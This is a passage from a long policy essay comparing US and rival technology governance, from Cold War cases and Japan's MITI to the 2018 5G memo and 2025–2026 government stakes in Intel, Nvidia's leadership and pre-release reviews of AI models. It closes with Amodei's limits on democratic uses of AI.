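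McDougall later became even more doubtful about state direction. In a 1997 preface to his book, quoted by the history of technology blog The Roots of Progress, he wrote that the federal government's planned "invention of the future" had failed even in space technology, the field that had seemed to suit it best. That brings him closer to Friedberg's view of what made America strong. His verdict is harsh, since the programme also produced weather, navigation and reconnaissance satellites, but it is easier to defend if the programme is judged against the cheap space travel that experts promised after Sputnik.

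### How much five cases can prove

Copying a rival's governance was rarer than copying its technology, even in a contest that both sides described as a struggle between systems.

| Case | Did either side copy the other's governance? | Main customer |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | No. Moscow copied a design, and Washington created its monopoly for its own reasons | The state |
| Sputnik | Partly. Washington directed more research but kept NASA civilian and open | The state |
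| Cybernetics | No. The feared Soviet system was never completed | The state |
| System/360 | No. Moscow copied a private company's product | Businesses and public bodies |
| Biological weapons | No. Washington abandoned the field | The state |

Even a few cases can disprove a sweeping claim. The United States opened nuclear power to private companies in the middle of a race and remained a leader in it, so a state does not always have to adopt its rival's institutions to keep up. State direction does not always slow a democracy down either, as Apollo demonstrates. The cases cannot establish how often either result would occur, because people remember them for their drama and they are not a random sample of the period's technologies.

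Knowing that the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 also makes American restraint look wise and Soviet planning look doomed. The officials who read Schlesinger's memorandum in 1962 did not know how the Cold War would end. If the Soviet economy had overtaken America's on Khrushchev's schedule, historians might now blame Congress for losing the Cold War by voting down the Gore–Holifield bill. Many things contributed to the Soviet collapse, and no one can isolate how much was due to the way Moscow governed technology.

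The Congressional Research Service identifies another difficulty in applying these precedents. The government was the customer for both the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, so it could declare success when the product worked, whatever the cost. Energy research after the 1973 oil crisis had to produce technologies that private buyers would want. The government spent $118 billion on it over 35 years, in 2008 dollars, with generally less impressive results. The goals also conflicted, because energy had to be clean, secure, and affordable.

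AI resembles the bomb in some military uses, where the armed forces may be the only buyer and can say what they need. But most of its users are companies and ordinary people, who will choose a model for its price, reliability and usefulness. IBM's System/360 is a better guide to that market than Apollo. In that case the Soviet planned economy copied a private American company, although one computer is weak evidence for a general rule.

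The Soviet Union is also an imperfect comparison for China. It had nothing like the price war between ByteDance and Alibaba, or a hedge fund that could finance a frontier AI lab. Its failures in computing are therefore weak evidence that China's mix of state direction and private competition will fail too.

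## Did the United States need Japan's model in the 1980s, or a state 5G network in 2018?

Unlike the Soviet Union, Japan challenged the United States through private companies that sold good products to ordinary customers and had their government's help. By the early 1980s many Americans believed they were losing because Japan had a better way of running a technology industry. In 2018 a White House official reached much the same conclusion about China and mobile networks. The United States adopted several Japanese practices but rejected a state 5G network.

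### How MITI organised research

Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) did not own the country's electronics companies. It typically chose a technology after long talks with companies and professors, had the companies form a temporary research association, and paid part of the cost. The companies sent engineers to work together, then went back to competing over products.

MITI's most admired project, begun in 1976, was on very-large-scale integration (VLSI), which means putting a very large number of transistors on one chip. Fujitsu, Hitachi, Mitsubishi Electric, NEC and Toshiba set up a joint laboratory with a government institute. They spent about 70 billion yen over four years, including 29 billion in subsidies, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *The Man Behind the Scenes of the VSLI Project*. CSIS's *Japan's Semiconductor Industrial Policy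 from the 1970s to Today* puts the government's investment at $300 million, but the whole 70 billion yen was worth roughly that much at the time.

METI, the ministry that succeeded MITI, reports that Japan's share of the semiconductor market rose from 28% in 1975 to 52% in 1988, and that products using the project's results brought in more than 2.2 trillion yen in the five years from 1983. These figures don't show how much of the growth the project caused, because the companies were also spending heavily on their own research and factories.

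In 1982 MITI started the Fifth Generation project to build computers that could reason from stored knowledge. It relied on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer draws conclusions from them. The project built five models of a machine for this purpose, including one with 512 processors, according to the IPSJ Computer Museum's *Start of the 5th Generation Computer Project for Knowledge-Based Information Processing*. It cost 54.15 billion yen, or about $417 million, and employed around 100 young engineers, according to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993).

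In June 1992 *The New York Times* reported that Japan's Fifth Generation project was ending without meeting many of its goals or producing technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The article, which Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, blames the speed at which the industry had changed direction. Japan was known for staying the course, which became a liability in this case. The government offered the software free to anyone. The project did train hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers.

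The Fifth Generation engineers were right that AI would need many processors working at once. But today's AI processors mostly train neural networks on huge amounts of data instead of applying rules that people have written.

Within a few years, Japan's trade ministry succeeded with the VLSI project and failed with the Fifth Generation project, using similar methods. The VLSI engineers knew what they were trying to make because denser chips were the industry's next step, while the Fifth Generation engineers had to guess what computers would be like ten years later. American AI laboratories mostly have to make similar guesses today, although building data centres and power lines is closer to the VLSI project.

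### What the United States borrowed

The House of Representatives published a study by Gresser (1980), *High Technology and Japanese Industrial Policy: A Strategy for U.S. Policymakers*. The Fifth Generation project then raised fears that Japan would overtake the American computer industry. American companies were also losing the market for memory chips, which Intel abandoned in 1985, and the Pentagon worried about depending on foreign suppliers. Some Democrats proposed a national industrial bank and a council to coordinate policy, which would have brought the country closer to having its own MITI.

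Congress created neither. The United States borrowed narrower things:

| American measure | What resembled Japan | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), 1982 | Rival companies shared research | The companies organised and paid for it |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 | A ten-year state programme for intelligent machines | The Pentagon ran it for military uses |
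| National Cooperative Research Act, 1984 | Rivals could cooperate with less legal risk | No ministry chose the projects |
| SEMATECH, 1987 | A joint laboratory with state money | Members could leave |

MCC and Strategic Computing were partly answers to Japan's Fifth Generation project. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, spent about $1 billion on Strategic Computing and hoped it would produce self-driving tanks. The programme paid for useful work on parallel computers and robot vehicles, but it also took on Japan's overambitious goal of general machine intelligence and came no closer to it than the Japanese did.

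The 1984 law borrowed more modestly from Japan's model. American antitrust law had made companies nervous about doing research with competitors. The 1984 law required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research, and it spared companies that registered their ventures from paying triple damages if they lost a case.

Washington also declined to fund at least one race with Japan. In 1989 American electronics companies asked for more than $1 billion in federal support to compete in high-definition television, and the first Bush administration refused. Japan had spent two decades developing an analogue system. An American company proposed an all-digital one in 1990, and by the time the Japanese sets reached the market, engineers already expected digital television to make them obsolete.

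### Did SEMATECH save the chip industry?

SEMATECH was the closest American copy of a MITI project. Fourteen companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in Austin, Texas, to improve American chip manufacturing. According to *High-tech R&D subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996), the government paid just under half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year, and each member contributed 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million. SEMATECH tested new equipment and shared what it learned with its members, but it could not sell chips itself. Three members had left by early 1993, complaining that it now mainly gave money to equipment makers.

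Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of what a research consortium like SEMATECH does. Companies may underinvest in research that also helps their competitors, in which case the consortium would commit them to doing more of it. Or they may be duplicating one another's work, in which case sharing research would let them spend less. A subsidy makes sense under the first explanation, but under the second, companies should be willing to share without one.

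The two economists compared members with other American chip companies from 1970 to 1993, adjusting for each company's age and past research spending and for industry-wide changes. Membership reduced research spending by 1.0 to 1.8% of sales. At the midpoint of 1.4%, the members in the sample, which had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, spent about $300 million less on research that year, reducing the industry's research spending by 9%. This fits the sharing explanation and does not necessarily mean that the companies learned less.

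It doesn't quite follow that the subsidy was unnecessary. In Irwin and Klenow's simplified model, 14 equal companies each pay 1% of sales and the government doubles the money, so the shared budget equals 28% of one company's sales. The sums then work out as follows:

1. If a company can use about 9% of the shared research in place of its own, it saves 2.4% of sales.
2. After its payment of 1%, it is ahead by 1.4%, which matches the estimate.
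3. Without the government's half, the same company would save 1.2% and be ahead by only 0.2%.

On these numbers, the companies had only a weak reason to cooperate without public money. SEMATECH announced in 1994 that it would give up its Pentagon subsidy and kept operating afterwards, which shows that members would pay for an established consortium. It is less clear whether they would have started one on their own.

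*SEMATECH Revisited*, a reassessment published by the National Academies, calls the estimated cut small and only marginally significant. That is a little harsh, because seven of Irwin and Klenow's eight estimates pass the usual statistical test. A bigger weakness is that their data covered only six of the 14 members. They also compared members with non-members, so their method would miss any benefit to both, such as better American equipment that every chipmaker could buy.

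Supporters of SEMATECH point to that kind of benefit. Executives told government auditors that they had begun buying more equipment from American manufacturers. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production. The auditors concluded in 1992 that a consortium of this kind could strengthen an industry while protecting the public's money. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) concluded instead that SEMATECH's record "should serve as a warning rather than a blueprint".

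The American industry did recover, but Irwin and Klenow give three reasons other than SEMATECH: the dollar had fallen, a trade agreement had reduced Japanese competition, and microprocessors, where American companies were strong, had become more important than memory chips. Profits also began to rise in 1988, only months after SEMATECH opened, too early for much of its research to have reached the factories. SEMATECH probably helped but was unlikely to have been the main cause.

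### Why Japan did not overtake the United States

Even a full recovery in chips would not explain why the United States kept its overall technological lead. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a country gains more from spreading a general-purpose technology, such as electricity or the computer, through its whole economy than from inventing it or dominating the industry that makes it. Spreading it takes many ordinary engineers, whom American universities trained in the computer age through computer science degrees.

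Japan led in consumer electronics and important chip components. But Ding told The Wire China that Japan "fell far behind in terms of computerization rates" and never sustained productivity growth fast enough to overtake the United States.

Trade policy explains the recovery in chips well, but it explains this wider result poorly. In 1986 Japan agreed to stop selling chips abroad below cost. The agreement helped American chipmakers but raised memory prices for American computer makers. If those higher prices affected the spread of computers at all, they would have slowed it.

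Japan's slump is a more serious alternative. The Tokyo stock market peaked on the last trading day of 1989, then collapsed, and years of stagnation followed. In the roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), David Kang calculates that Japan's economy grew by less than 1% a year from 1990 to 2019. At 3% a year, it would have reached about $11 trillion instead of $6.2 trillion. He blames Japan's failure to reform, and adds that a country with a much smaller population was never likely to match the American economy. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, because in the early 1990s its economy reached 71% of the size of America's and its output per person reached about 85% of the American level.

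Japan's slump and its slow computerisation are hard to separate, since companies that are short of money buy fewer computers and companies with outdated methods grow slowly. But Ding's theory can explain why American productivity sped up in the 1990s, which a Japanese banking crisis can't. His theory probably explains much of America's success, and the slump much of Japan's failure.

Ding's theory has weaknesses as a guide to policy. Daniel Drezner objects that nobody can be sure which technologies are general-purpose until much later, and that Ding says little about the politics of spreading them. Ding suggests that decentralised systems may change what they teach faster, but presents this as a question for further research.

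If Ding is right, the United States stayed ahead of Japan mainly because of strengths it already had. The government helped by funding much of the research in university computing departments, but this was not a Japanese method. Ding's theory is less reassuring about China. He thought in 2024 that the United States was better placed to spread AI skills, but Beijing's AI Plus plan targets the kind of diffusion he considers decisive.

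### The 5G memo

In January 2018 the news site Axios obtained a memo and slides by Robert Spalding, an Air Force general who worked for the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. Spalding wanted a single national network for 5G, the fifth generation of mobile technology, within three years. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2018), he preferred that the government build it and rent access to carriers such as AT&T and Verizon. He compared it to President Eisenhower's interstate highways. The alternative was to let the carriers build competing networks, which he thought could take longer and cost more.

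AI was part of the reason for the proposed network. Spalding wrote that China was slowly winning the "algorithm battles" and that without the network the United States would be at "a permanent disadvantage to China in the information domain". According to Quartz's *The Trump team's idea to counter China with nationalized 5G*, the memo also called data the oil of the century and said that China had built the largest reserve. Kai-Fu Lee popularized the comparison of data to oil later that year.

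The proposal was less advanced than the headlines suggested. A person familiar with it told Axios that the draft was old and that a newer version left open who should own the network. An official told Fortune (2018) that the administration was debating the idea at a low level.

Both parties opposed the plan almost at once. All five members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the airwaves, rejected it, according to In Compliance's *FCC Commissioners Oppose Nationalization of 5G Network*. The chairman, Ajit Pai, called it "a costly and counterproductive distraction". Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat and former telecoms investor, called it expensive and duplicative in *Statement Of U.S. Sen. Mark R. Warner* (2018), and cited earlier estimates of more than $30 billion. The carriers talked of costs in the hundreds of billions, according to Fox Business' *U.S. FCC chief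 says he would oppose federal 5G network*, but they stood to lose customers to a state network.

Keith Hennessey, formerly President George W. Bush's chief economic adviser, saw the plan as an attempt to use China as a model for American policy. He put twenty questions to Spalding, the plan's author, including one about local rules on where antennas could go. Spalding wanted the federal government to override these rules because they slowed construction. Hennessey pointed out that overriding them would speed up private networks just as much, so it was no reason for the government to build a network itself.

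A milder version of the idea returned in 2019, when Newt Gingrich, a former Speaker of the House, and Brad Parscale, Trump's campaign manager, supported a plan for a single operator to share government airwaves with the carriers (Fortune, *Can the U.S. Compete With China on 5G*, 2019). That April, Trump rejected a government-led network, saying "it won't be nearly as good, nearly as fast".

### What the United States did instead

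Washington sold airwaves to private carriers and made it easier for them to build networks. In remarks published by the White House, Trump and Pai described a 90-day limit for local governments to approve new equipment, a cap on the fees those governments could charge, and lighter rules for small antennas. The industry was expected to invest $275 billion. The administration also restricted equipment from Huawei, the Chinese company that led the world market, and pressed allies to do the same.

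This approach had a flaw that the memo might have avoided. The first auctions sold very high-frequency airwaves, which carry a lot of data but only over short distances. Axios' *Federal takeover of 5G wireless network raises significant concerns* (2018) reports that Spalding had wanted to use mid-band airwaves, which reach much further. The FCC did not complete a large mid-band auction until early 2021. Spalding was right about the airwaves, but the government could sell them without building a network.

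The Hudson Institute's *Debunking the 5G Nationalization Myth* (2020) blames the plan's opponents for a delay during which Huawei signed up more than ninety countries. It also argues that nobody had intended to nationalise anything and that Spalding lost his job because of the uproar. The claim about nationalisation is hard to accept, because one of the two options in the documents was for the government to pay for and build the network. The delay was real, but a network inside the United States would have given other countries an alternative to Huawei only if an American company could also make the equipment.

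*The Huawei Moment*, by Rubin, Loera Martinez and colleagues, describes how the United States was about to install 5G without a domestic company capable of supplying a complete and secure network. American carriers bought equipment from Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Relying on allies offset China's advantage without copying its system, although it left the United States without a major supplier of its own.

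China built the larger network, with more than four million 5G base stations by the end of 2024. *5G China vs US Race Free Markets Are the Way to Victory*, a National Review article opposing state control, had conceded that Beijing could order its companies to install equipment seemingly overnight. Huawei remained the largest maker of telecoms equipment despite American sanctions. American carriers covered most of the population, but good mid-band service arrived late.

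The United States has not suffered the permanent disadvantage that Spalding predicted. Almost nine years later, American laboratories still lead in AI. They train their models in data centres, and people can use a chatbot over an older mobile network or a cable. Axios reasonably asked at the time what a mobile network had to do with AI. State direction did get China more 5G, but the extra 5G has mattered much less for AI than Spalding assumed in the memo.

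### When to borrow and when to refuse

The contest with Japan supports selective borrowing. The 1984 law cost almost nothing, and SEMATECH was voluntary, limited to one problem and free of federal subsidy within about a decade, so the failure of either would have done little damage. But the evidence does not show that the United States had to borrow even these measures. The chip industry might have recovered without them because of a cheaper dollar, the trade agreement and the rise of the microprocessor.

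The 5G case supports refusing state ownership. Private companies were already willing to pay for the network, so the government would have risked displacing their investment to solve a problem that was mostly about permits and airwaves. Washington adopted the permitting part of Spalding's plan by limiting how long local governments could delay construction. It left the hardest problem, the lack of an American manufacturer, largely unsolved, but a state-owned network would not have solved that by itself either.

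## How far has the United States already moved towards state control of AI?

President Trump rejected a government-led 5G network in 2019, but six years later his administration became Intel's largest shareholder. By November 2026 Washington owned part of about 40 companies and had asked AI developers for early access to their new models. The president had also pressed the board of Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, to take back its chief executive. Critics call this state capitalism, meaning an economy in which the state guides the decisions of nominally private firms, often as a shareholder. But there is no sign that the government owns part of any frontier laboratory. Competition with China also explains less of this record than its resemblance to China's approach might suggest.

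### Washington as a shareholder

In August 2025 the government agreed to pay $8.9 billion for 433 million Intel shares, or 9.9% of the company. Much of the money came from unpaid grants that it had already promised Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law subsidising American chip factories, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so it can't use the shares to run the company.

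The shares were worth $61 billion at their peak. A fall in the market had cut that to about $41 billion by late October 2026, according to *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026), the Chinese financial site 金融界's summary of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*.

Totals vary by source because no agency publishes an official list of the government's holdings (Ehsan, 2026, *Trump’s Washington Is Now a Shareholder in 40 Companies*). *Washington’s Growing Portfolio* (Hillman, 2026), a Council on Foreign Relations tracker, counted 39 deals worth $27.7 billion by July 30, 24 of them announced by the Commerce Department. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, counted only 34 deals on October 2 but 40 three weeks later. The *Journal* counted 43 at the end of October, worth about $30 billion.

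Many of these companies have little to do with AI, including mining firms and a company competing for Venezuelan oil, in which the government took a 35% stake. The sums are also small beside private spending on AI. Madhani and Rugaber (2026) report in *Why Donald Trump believed he needed to get Jensen Huang back*, for the Associated Press, that the biggest technology companies spent roughly $800 billion on data centres and their equipment in 2026. All the government's deals since January 2025 total less than 4% of that.

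In early June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI laboratories, The Cairo Review reports. This was still only an idea in December. Such stakes would bring the United States much closer to China, where state bodies already own part of Moonshot and other laboratories. The Cairo Review also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence, and interprets it as an early sign of contingency planning.

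### Early access to new models

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an order asking developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before release. The order gives officials no authority to approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). Agencies had 60 days to write classified tests of hacking ability that would determine which models the order covers. OpenAI promised within days to take part (Dent, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*, 2026). An official has since said that the framework is final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

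The order was a sharp change for Trump, as Cameron (2026) argues in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*. But President Biden had already used the Defense Production Act in 2023 to require developers of powerful models to report their safety-test results. Trump repealed Biden's order in 2025, so under his own order the government is asking for something that the law once partly required. Trump's order goes further in one respect, by letting officials test the model themselves.

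A company that depends on Washington for permits, contracts and export licences may find it hard to refuse a "voluntary" test. Several AI executives reportedly believe that the government now expects early access, which The Cairo Review compares to an informal review before release. In *美发布新版人工智能行政令*, an article on the Chinese military's news site, Wang Daning (王大宁, 2026) expects the voluntary tests to become requirements, because developers will feel pressure to prove to customers that their models are safe. A writer for the Chinese military has reason to be suspicious of American intentions, but American executives seem to have noticed the same pressure.

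Around the same time, the government ordered a temporary restriction on access to Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5. Amazon's cloud business had reportedly alerted officials, who believed that somebody had found a way round the model's safeguards. The officials gave no evidence or details, and Anthropic argued that the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions.

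The Cairo Review considers the confusion over who had the authority to hold back a model more important than the flaw itself. Cloud companies, intelligence agencies, White House officials and the developer apparently improvised a procedure. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November, but Congress has still not decided who has the final say.

The journal calls this process soft nationalisation, in which the state gains control over a company's key decisions without owning it. It expects the government first to gain visibility into what the laboratories are building, then to set conditions on training and release, and then to build classified work and military needs into the companies' operations. It expects a formal takeover only if all this fails or there is a crisis. The United States has reached the first stage by mostly voluntary means and tried out the second with Fable 5.

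Most recently, Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4. The *Washington Examiner* reported that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead it. The choice suggests that the president sees AI largely as a security matter. But a task force coordinates agencies and cannot give them any power over companies beyond what Congress has granted.

### The return of Jensen Huang

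The United States has begun taking a direct financial interest in the companies that make AI chips. In August 2025 the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel, paid for largely with grants the company had already been awarded. The same month, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in exchange for export licenses. The Intel stake is passive and comes with no board seat, so the government does not run the company.

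Trump spent the following days arguing that Nvidia should reinstate Huang. On Sunday, November 22, he called into a board meeting to make the case himself, and on Monday the directors voted unanimously to bring Huang back. Mollman, in *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*, quotes Nvidia's statement that "input from senior levels of the United States government" had convinced the board that Huang posed no national security risk. Trump told CNBC, "I convinced them," and according to PBS News' *Huang's reinstatement at Nvidia sparks fury in Congress* (2026), he also said that the board did "what we wanted them to do".

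On December 3, Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, Mollman and Feldman (2026) report in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Senators discussed subpoenaing Nvidia's directors, and the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on December 17. On December 4, an investor sued the directors for breaching their duties by rehiring Huang, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia board sued by investor for rehiring Jensen Huang after affairs* (2026).

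### How closely the steps resemble China's

| American step | Nearest Chinese practice | Ownership and votes | Legal basis and courts | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel shares | State fund's stake in DeepSeek | Washington has 9.9% but mostly votes with the board; the Chinese state has 0.28%, reportedly with free votes | A contract that an American court could review; no independent court in China | Yes, but Washington still owed it grants |
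| June 2026 order | Filing a public chatbot with the regulator | None in either country | A request in the United States; a binding rule in China | Yes in the United States; no in China |
| Fable 5 restriction | Direct instructions to companies | None in either country | American authority unclear | Anthropic objected, but the restriction went ahead |
| Nvidia | Pressure on founders and boards | No known federal stake | No formal order; an investor is suing the directors | The board held out for less than a week |

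The Intel stake shows that the size of a shareholding is a poor measure of control. Washington owns a far larger part of Intel than Beijing owns of DeepSeek, but it has agreed to give up control over most of its votes. Some smaller American deals look closer to China's approach. In 2025 the government let Japan's Nippon Steel buy US Steel on condition that Washington received a golden share, which lets it block decisions such as moving the company's headquarters. In the Cato article *Trump Administration's Equity Portfolio Reaches 34 Deals*, Smitson (2026) thinks a new Pentagon stake in tungsten also looks like a golden share.

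Courts are the clearest difference between the two countries. Anthropic, unlike a Chinese lab, could take its dispute with the Pentagon to independent judges, and it won one of its two cases. But courts protect companies only if somebody brings a case, and a company that has signed a deal with the government rarely wants to go to court over whether the government had the legal power to demand it. This is probably one reason the legal authority for several of the share purchases remains largely untested.

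The Nvidia episode is even harder for a court to review, because Trump issued no order. A *Wall Street Journal* editorial quoted in *Is America still a capitalist country?* (Mathis, 2026) says Nvidia's directors were "worried about regulatory and legal risks" if they ignored him. It compares Trump with Xi Jinping, who can give orders to private companies. The comparison is fair as to method, since Chinese officials also get their way with private companies largely because executives know what the state could do to them.

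Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a professor of management at Yale, went further and called such government "Maoism". That is an exaggeration, since Mao's government abolished private companies almost entirely. It also leaves out that members of the president's own party questioned Huang in public within two weeks and threatened to subpoena a cabinet member. Nothing like that followed when Beijing stopped Ant Group's share sale in 2020.

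### Was China the cause?

Rare earths are where one would expect Washington to act first if it were copying Beijing, because Chinese methods had worked there. After decades of state support, China refines most of the world's supply of these metals, which go into magnets for motors and weapons. In April 2025 it restricted exports of several of them. Three months later the Pentagon agreed to buy shares in MP Materials, the main American producer, and guaranteed it a minimum price. The deal responded to a real Chinese advantage with partly Chinese methods, but it concerned mining and magnets rather than AI models.

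The Intel deal looks more like a negotiated exchange. On August 7, 2025, Trump demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign because of his ties to Chinese companies. They met four days later, and Trump announced the deal on August 22. He said that Tan had come in wanting to keep his job and ended up giving the country $10 billion. Lutnick argued that taxpayers should get shares in return for their grants.

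Rivalry with China helps explain why Washington cares whether Intel survives. Factories in Taiwan, which China claims, make most of the world's advanced chips. But Congress had already responded to the danger of relying on them in 2022 by offering grants. The form of support changed in 2025, and the timing and officials' own words suggest that the reasons were revenue and Trump's way of negotiating.

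An earlier deal with Nvidia is even harder to explain as competition with China. Under pressure from Trump, the company agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from selling older AI chips to China. A government concerned only with staying ahead would have blocked the sales or allowed them for strategic reasons. Taking a share of the revenue gives the United States a financial interest in supplying its rival.

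Security fears explain the June order better. The order is largely about cybersecurity, and Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos model from the public because it could find software flaws. If anything, competition with China made the order milder. According to Wang Daning, an early version gave the government 90 days with each model, some in the industry wanted 14, and the White House settled on 30. He thinks the administration was trying to balance security against its rivalry with other great powers. The Fable 5 restriction also began with a suspected security flaw. The Cairo Review says officials may have had secret information about Chinese access to the underlying model, but doubts that this was the main reason for the restriction.

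When Trump explained why he had helped Huang, he said he worried that a Chinese company might hire Huang and that the United States would then fall behind. But Madhani and Rugaber also describe Trump's alarm at the falling stock market, his loyalty to a trusted adviser and donor, and his resentment that Huang had lost his job over affairs. In *Too big to fail*, Curi, Caputo and Isenstadt (2026) quote a source who said "Jensen is too big to fail". On the day Huang returned, the S&P 500 rose 4.7% and Nvidia's shares rose more than 30%.

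The president also had a personal interest. At the end of 2025 he held between $12.5 million and $58 million in Nvidia, though the White House says that outside managers run his portfolio using models that copy stock indexes. Rescuing Nvidia would be an odd choice if beating China were his overriding aim, because the company had been lobbying his administration to let it sell China more chips.

Even when officials were concerned about China, they seldom presented Chinese institutions as a model. Trump wanted to keep Huang's knowledge in America, which is about capability rather than governance. A realist might answer that rivalry can shape policy even if nobody mentions it, and chips and AI would matter less to Washington without a Chinese rival. But rivalry can explain which industries get the government's attention much better than what the government then does to them. Washington faced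 the same rivalry when it gave grants under Biden and took shares under Trump, and when it issued a compulsory reporting rule in 2023 and a voluntary one in 2026.

### The case for the deals and the case against

Supporters of the shareholdings can point to the government's paper gain of about $32 billion on Intel, which is more than it has put into all of its deals together. Under the old grants, taxpayers would have carried much of the risk and Intel's other shareholders would have kept most of the profit. Critics can reply that the holding lost $20 billion from its peak, and that owning part of one chipmaker gives the government a reason to favour it over others. Jonathan Hillman of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted by 金融界, wants Washington to track its investments and adjust them when necessary, but not to measure returns in dollars alone. Looking beyond dollars is sensible for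 a mine that supplies weapons factories, but it also makes failure easier to excuse, since officials can always say that a losing investment improved security.

Public ownership also has American precedents. In the 1930s the government bought shares in thousands of banks, and in 2009 it took a majority of General Motors. Klaassen objects that earlier bailouts were rescues, but calls the new stakes "bids for control, without an exit strategy". Her point about the exit is strong, because the government sold its last General Motors shares in 2013 but has set no date for selling its Intel shares. Her point about control fits Intel less well. The company had lost almost $19 billion in 2024, so the deal was partly a rescue, and an owner seeking control would not have given away its votes. The government intervened most forcefully at Nvidia, and it needed no shares to do so.

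Supply security is the best argument for government shareholdings. A private mine can fail if Chinese producers cut their prices, and the United States might then have no supplier in a war. Scott Lincicome of Cato, in *American Free Enterprise Is Under Attack* (2026), warns that "state corporatism" threatens the dynamism and innovation on which American prosperity rests. Defenders of the shareholdings can fairly answer that American rare earths had little dynamism to lose. But the government could guarantee a mine's prices without buying shares. It did both for MP Materials, so that deal can't show that ownership was necessary.

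Intervention can also help China, the rival it is supposed to hold back. The Cairo Review warns that each new government power over American model releases makes open models, particularly Chinese ones, more attractive, because a company that has downloaded a model need not worry about Washington cutting off its access. The Fable 5 restriction was temporary, but a business that relied on the model could not know how long it would last.

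A future Democratic president may not want to give these powers back. *Trump Equity Portfolio Hits 40* (DeHaven, 2026) quotes Daleep Singh, an economic adviser to President Biden, as saying that "we have to institutionalize industrial policy". *Trump turned the government into an investor. Democrats have shopping plans, too* (Mueller, 2026) reports that progressives are already considering how to use the stakes for their own goals after the 2028 election. The voting agreement would limit what they could do with Intel, but the golden share in US Steel will stay with the government after Trump leaves office.

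## Does matching China give up the values the race is meant to defend?

Copying China could be a mistake even if it helps the United States win the AI race. Americans who want to beat China usually say they are defending political freedom, independent courts and limits on what the state may do to its citizens. If the country gives these up to win, it could keep its lead in AI but lose the values contest, the competition over which political principles AI will serve.

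### From Kennan's warning to Amodei's rule

The best-known version of this objection is in the "long telegram" that George F. Kennan, an American diplomat in Moscow, sent in 1946 when Washington asked him to explain Soviet behaviour. He ended by urging Americans to keep faith in their own methods. He warned that the greatest danger in dealing with Soviet communism was that Americans would let themselves "become like those with whom we are coping".

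Kennan expected his country to win. He called the Soviet Union by far the weaker side, doubted that its system could survive repeated changes of leader, and thought the United States could handle it without a general war. He also believed that solving problems at home was worth "a thousand diplomatic notes", so he saw a healthy free society as both a means of winning and the thing to protect. Someone who thinks China is a stronger rival than the Soviet Union was in 1946 can share Kennan's values and still doubt that following his advice is as safe today.

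Eighty years later, in January 2026, Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, turned a similar idea into a rule for AI. Democracies should use it for national defence in every way "except those which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". He wants them to outclass autocracies militarily, so he favours matching China's capability and more. His rule limits how they do it. He considers two uses illegitimate in all circumstances:

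- Mass surveillance of a country's own people. Amodei thinks the American government could probably record every conversation in public places without breaking the Constitution. Nobody could have sorted through the recordings before, but AI could transcribe them all and work out the loyalties of most citizens. He would support a new law or even a constitutional amendment against this.
- Mass propaganda. An AI system that knew somebody for years could use that knowledge to shape their opinions.

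Two other uses are harder to judge, because democracies may need them for defence:

- Fully autonomous weapons. Drones have been important in defending Ukraine, though most still have human operators. Amodei's main fear is too few "fingers on the button", so that a handful of people could run a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.
- Strategic decision-making. AI could advise a government on diplomacy and war, and could also advise a leader on how to seize power.

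For these he asks for great caution and oversight, perhaps by branches of government other than the executive.

Amodei is an interested party. Anthropic sells AI to defence and intelligence agencies, and he published the essay while it was negotiating with the Pentagon over similar limits. He also calls for blocking chip sales to China, which would hold back Anthropic's competitors. But he lists AI companies among the possible abusers of AI, and Anthropic later lost government business because it held to its limits, so self-interest can't explain his whole position.

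His rule also covers less than the matching claim, because it is about what a government does with AI, while much of the matching claim is about how a government treats AI companies. Collecting citizens' private messages to train models would plainly conflict with his rule, but a public investment fund would not. Whether state ownership of a laboratory conflicted with it would depend on what the state did with the models.

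### How values might spread

A victory for American AI would not necessarily spread American values. In *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, Drexel (2026) describes three ways the rivalry could determine which values AI serves.

In the first model, breakaway dominance, one country gets so far ahead that its culture and institutions spread with its power, as Britain's did after the industrial revolution. Washington then has little reason to think about values, because winning will spread them. Drexel, a fellow at the Hudson Institute, considers this model the most popular and the least likely. Chinese laboratories are only months behind, and the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted just four years.

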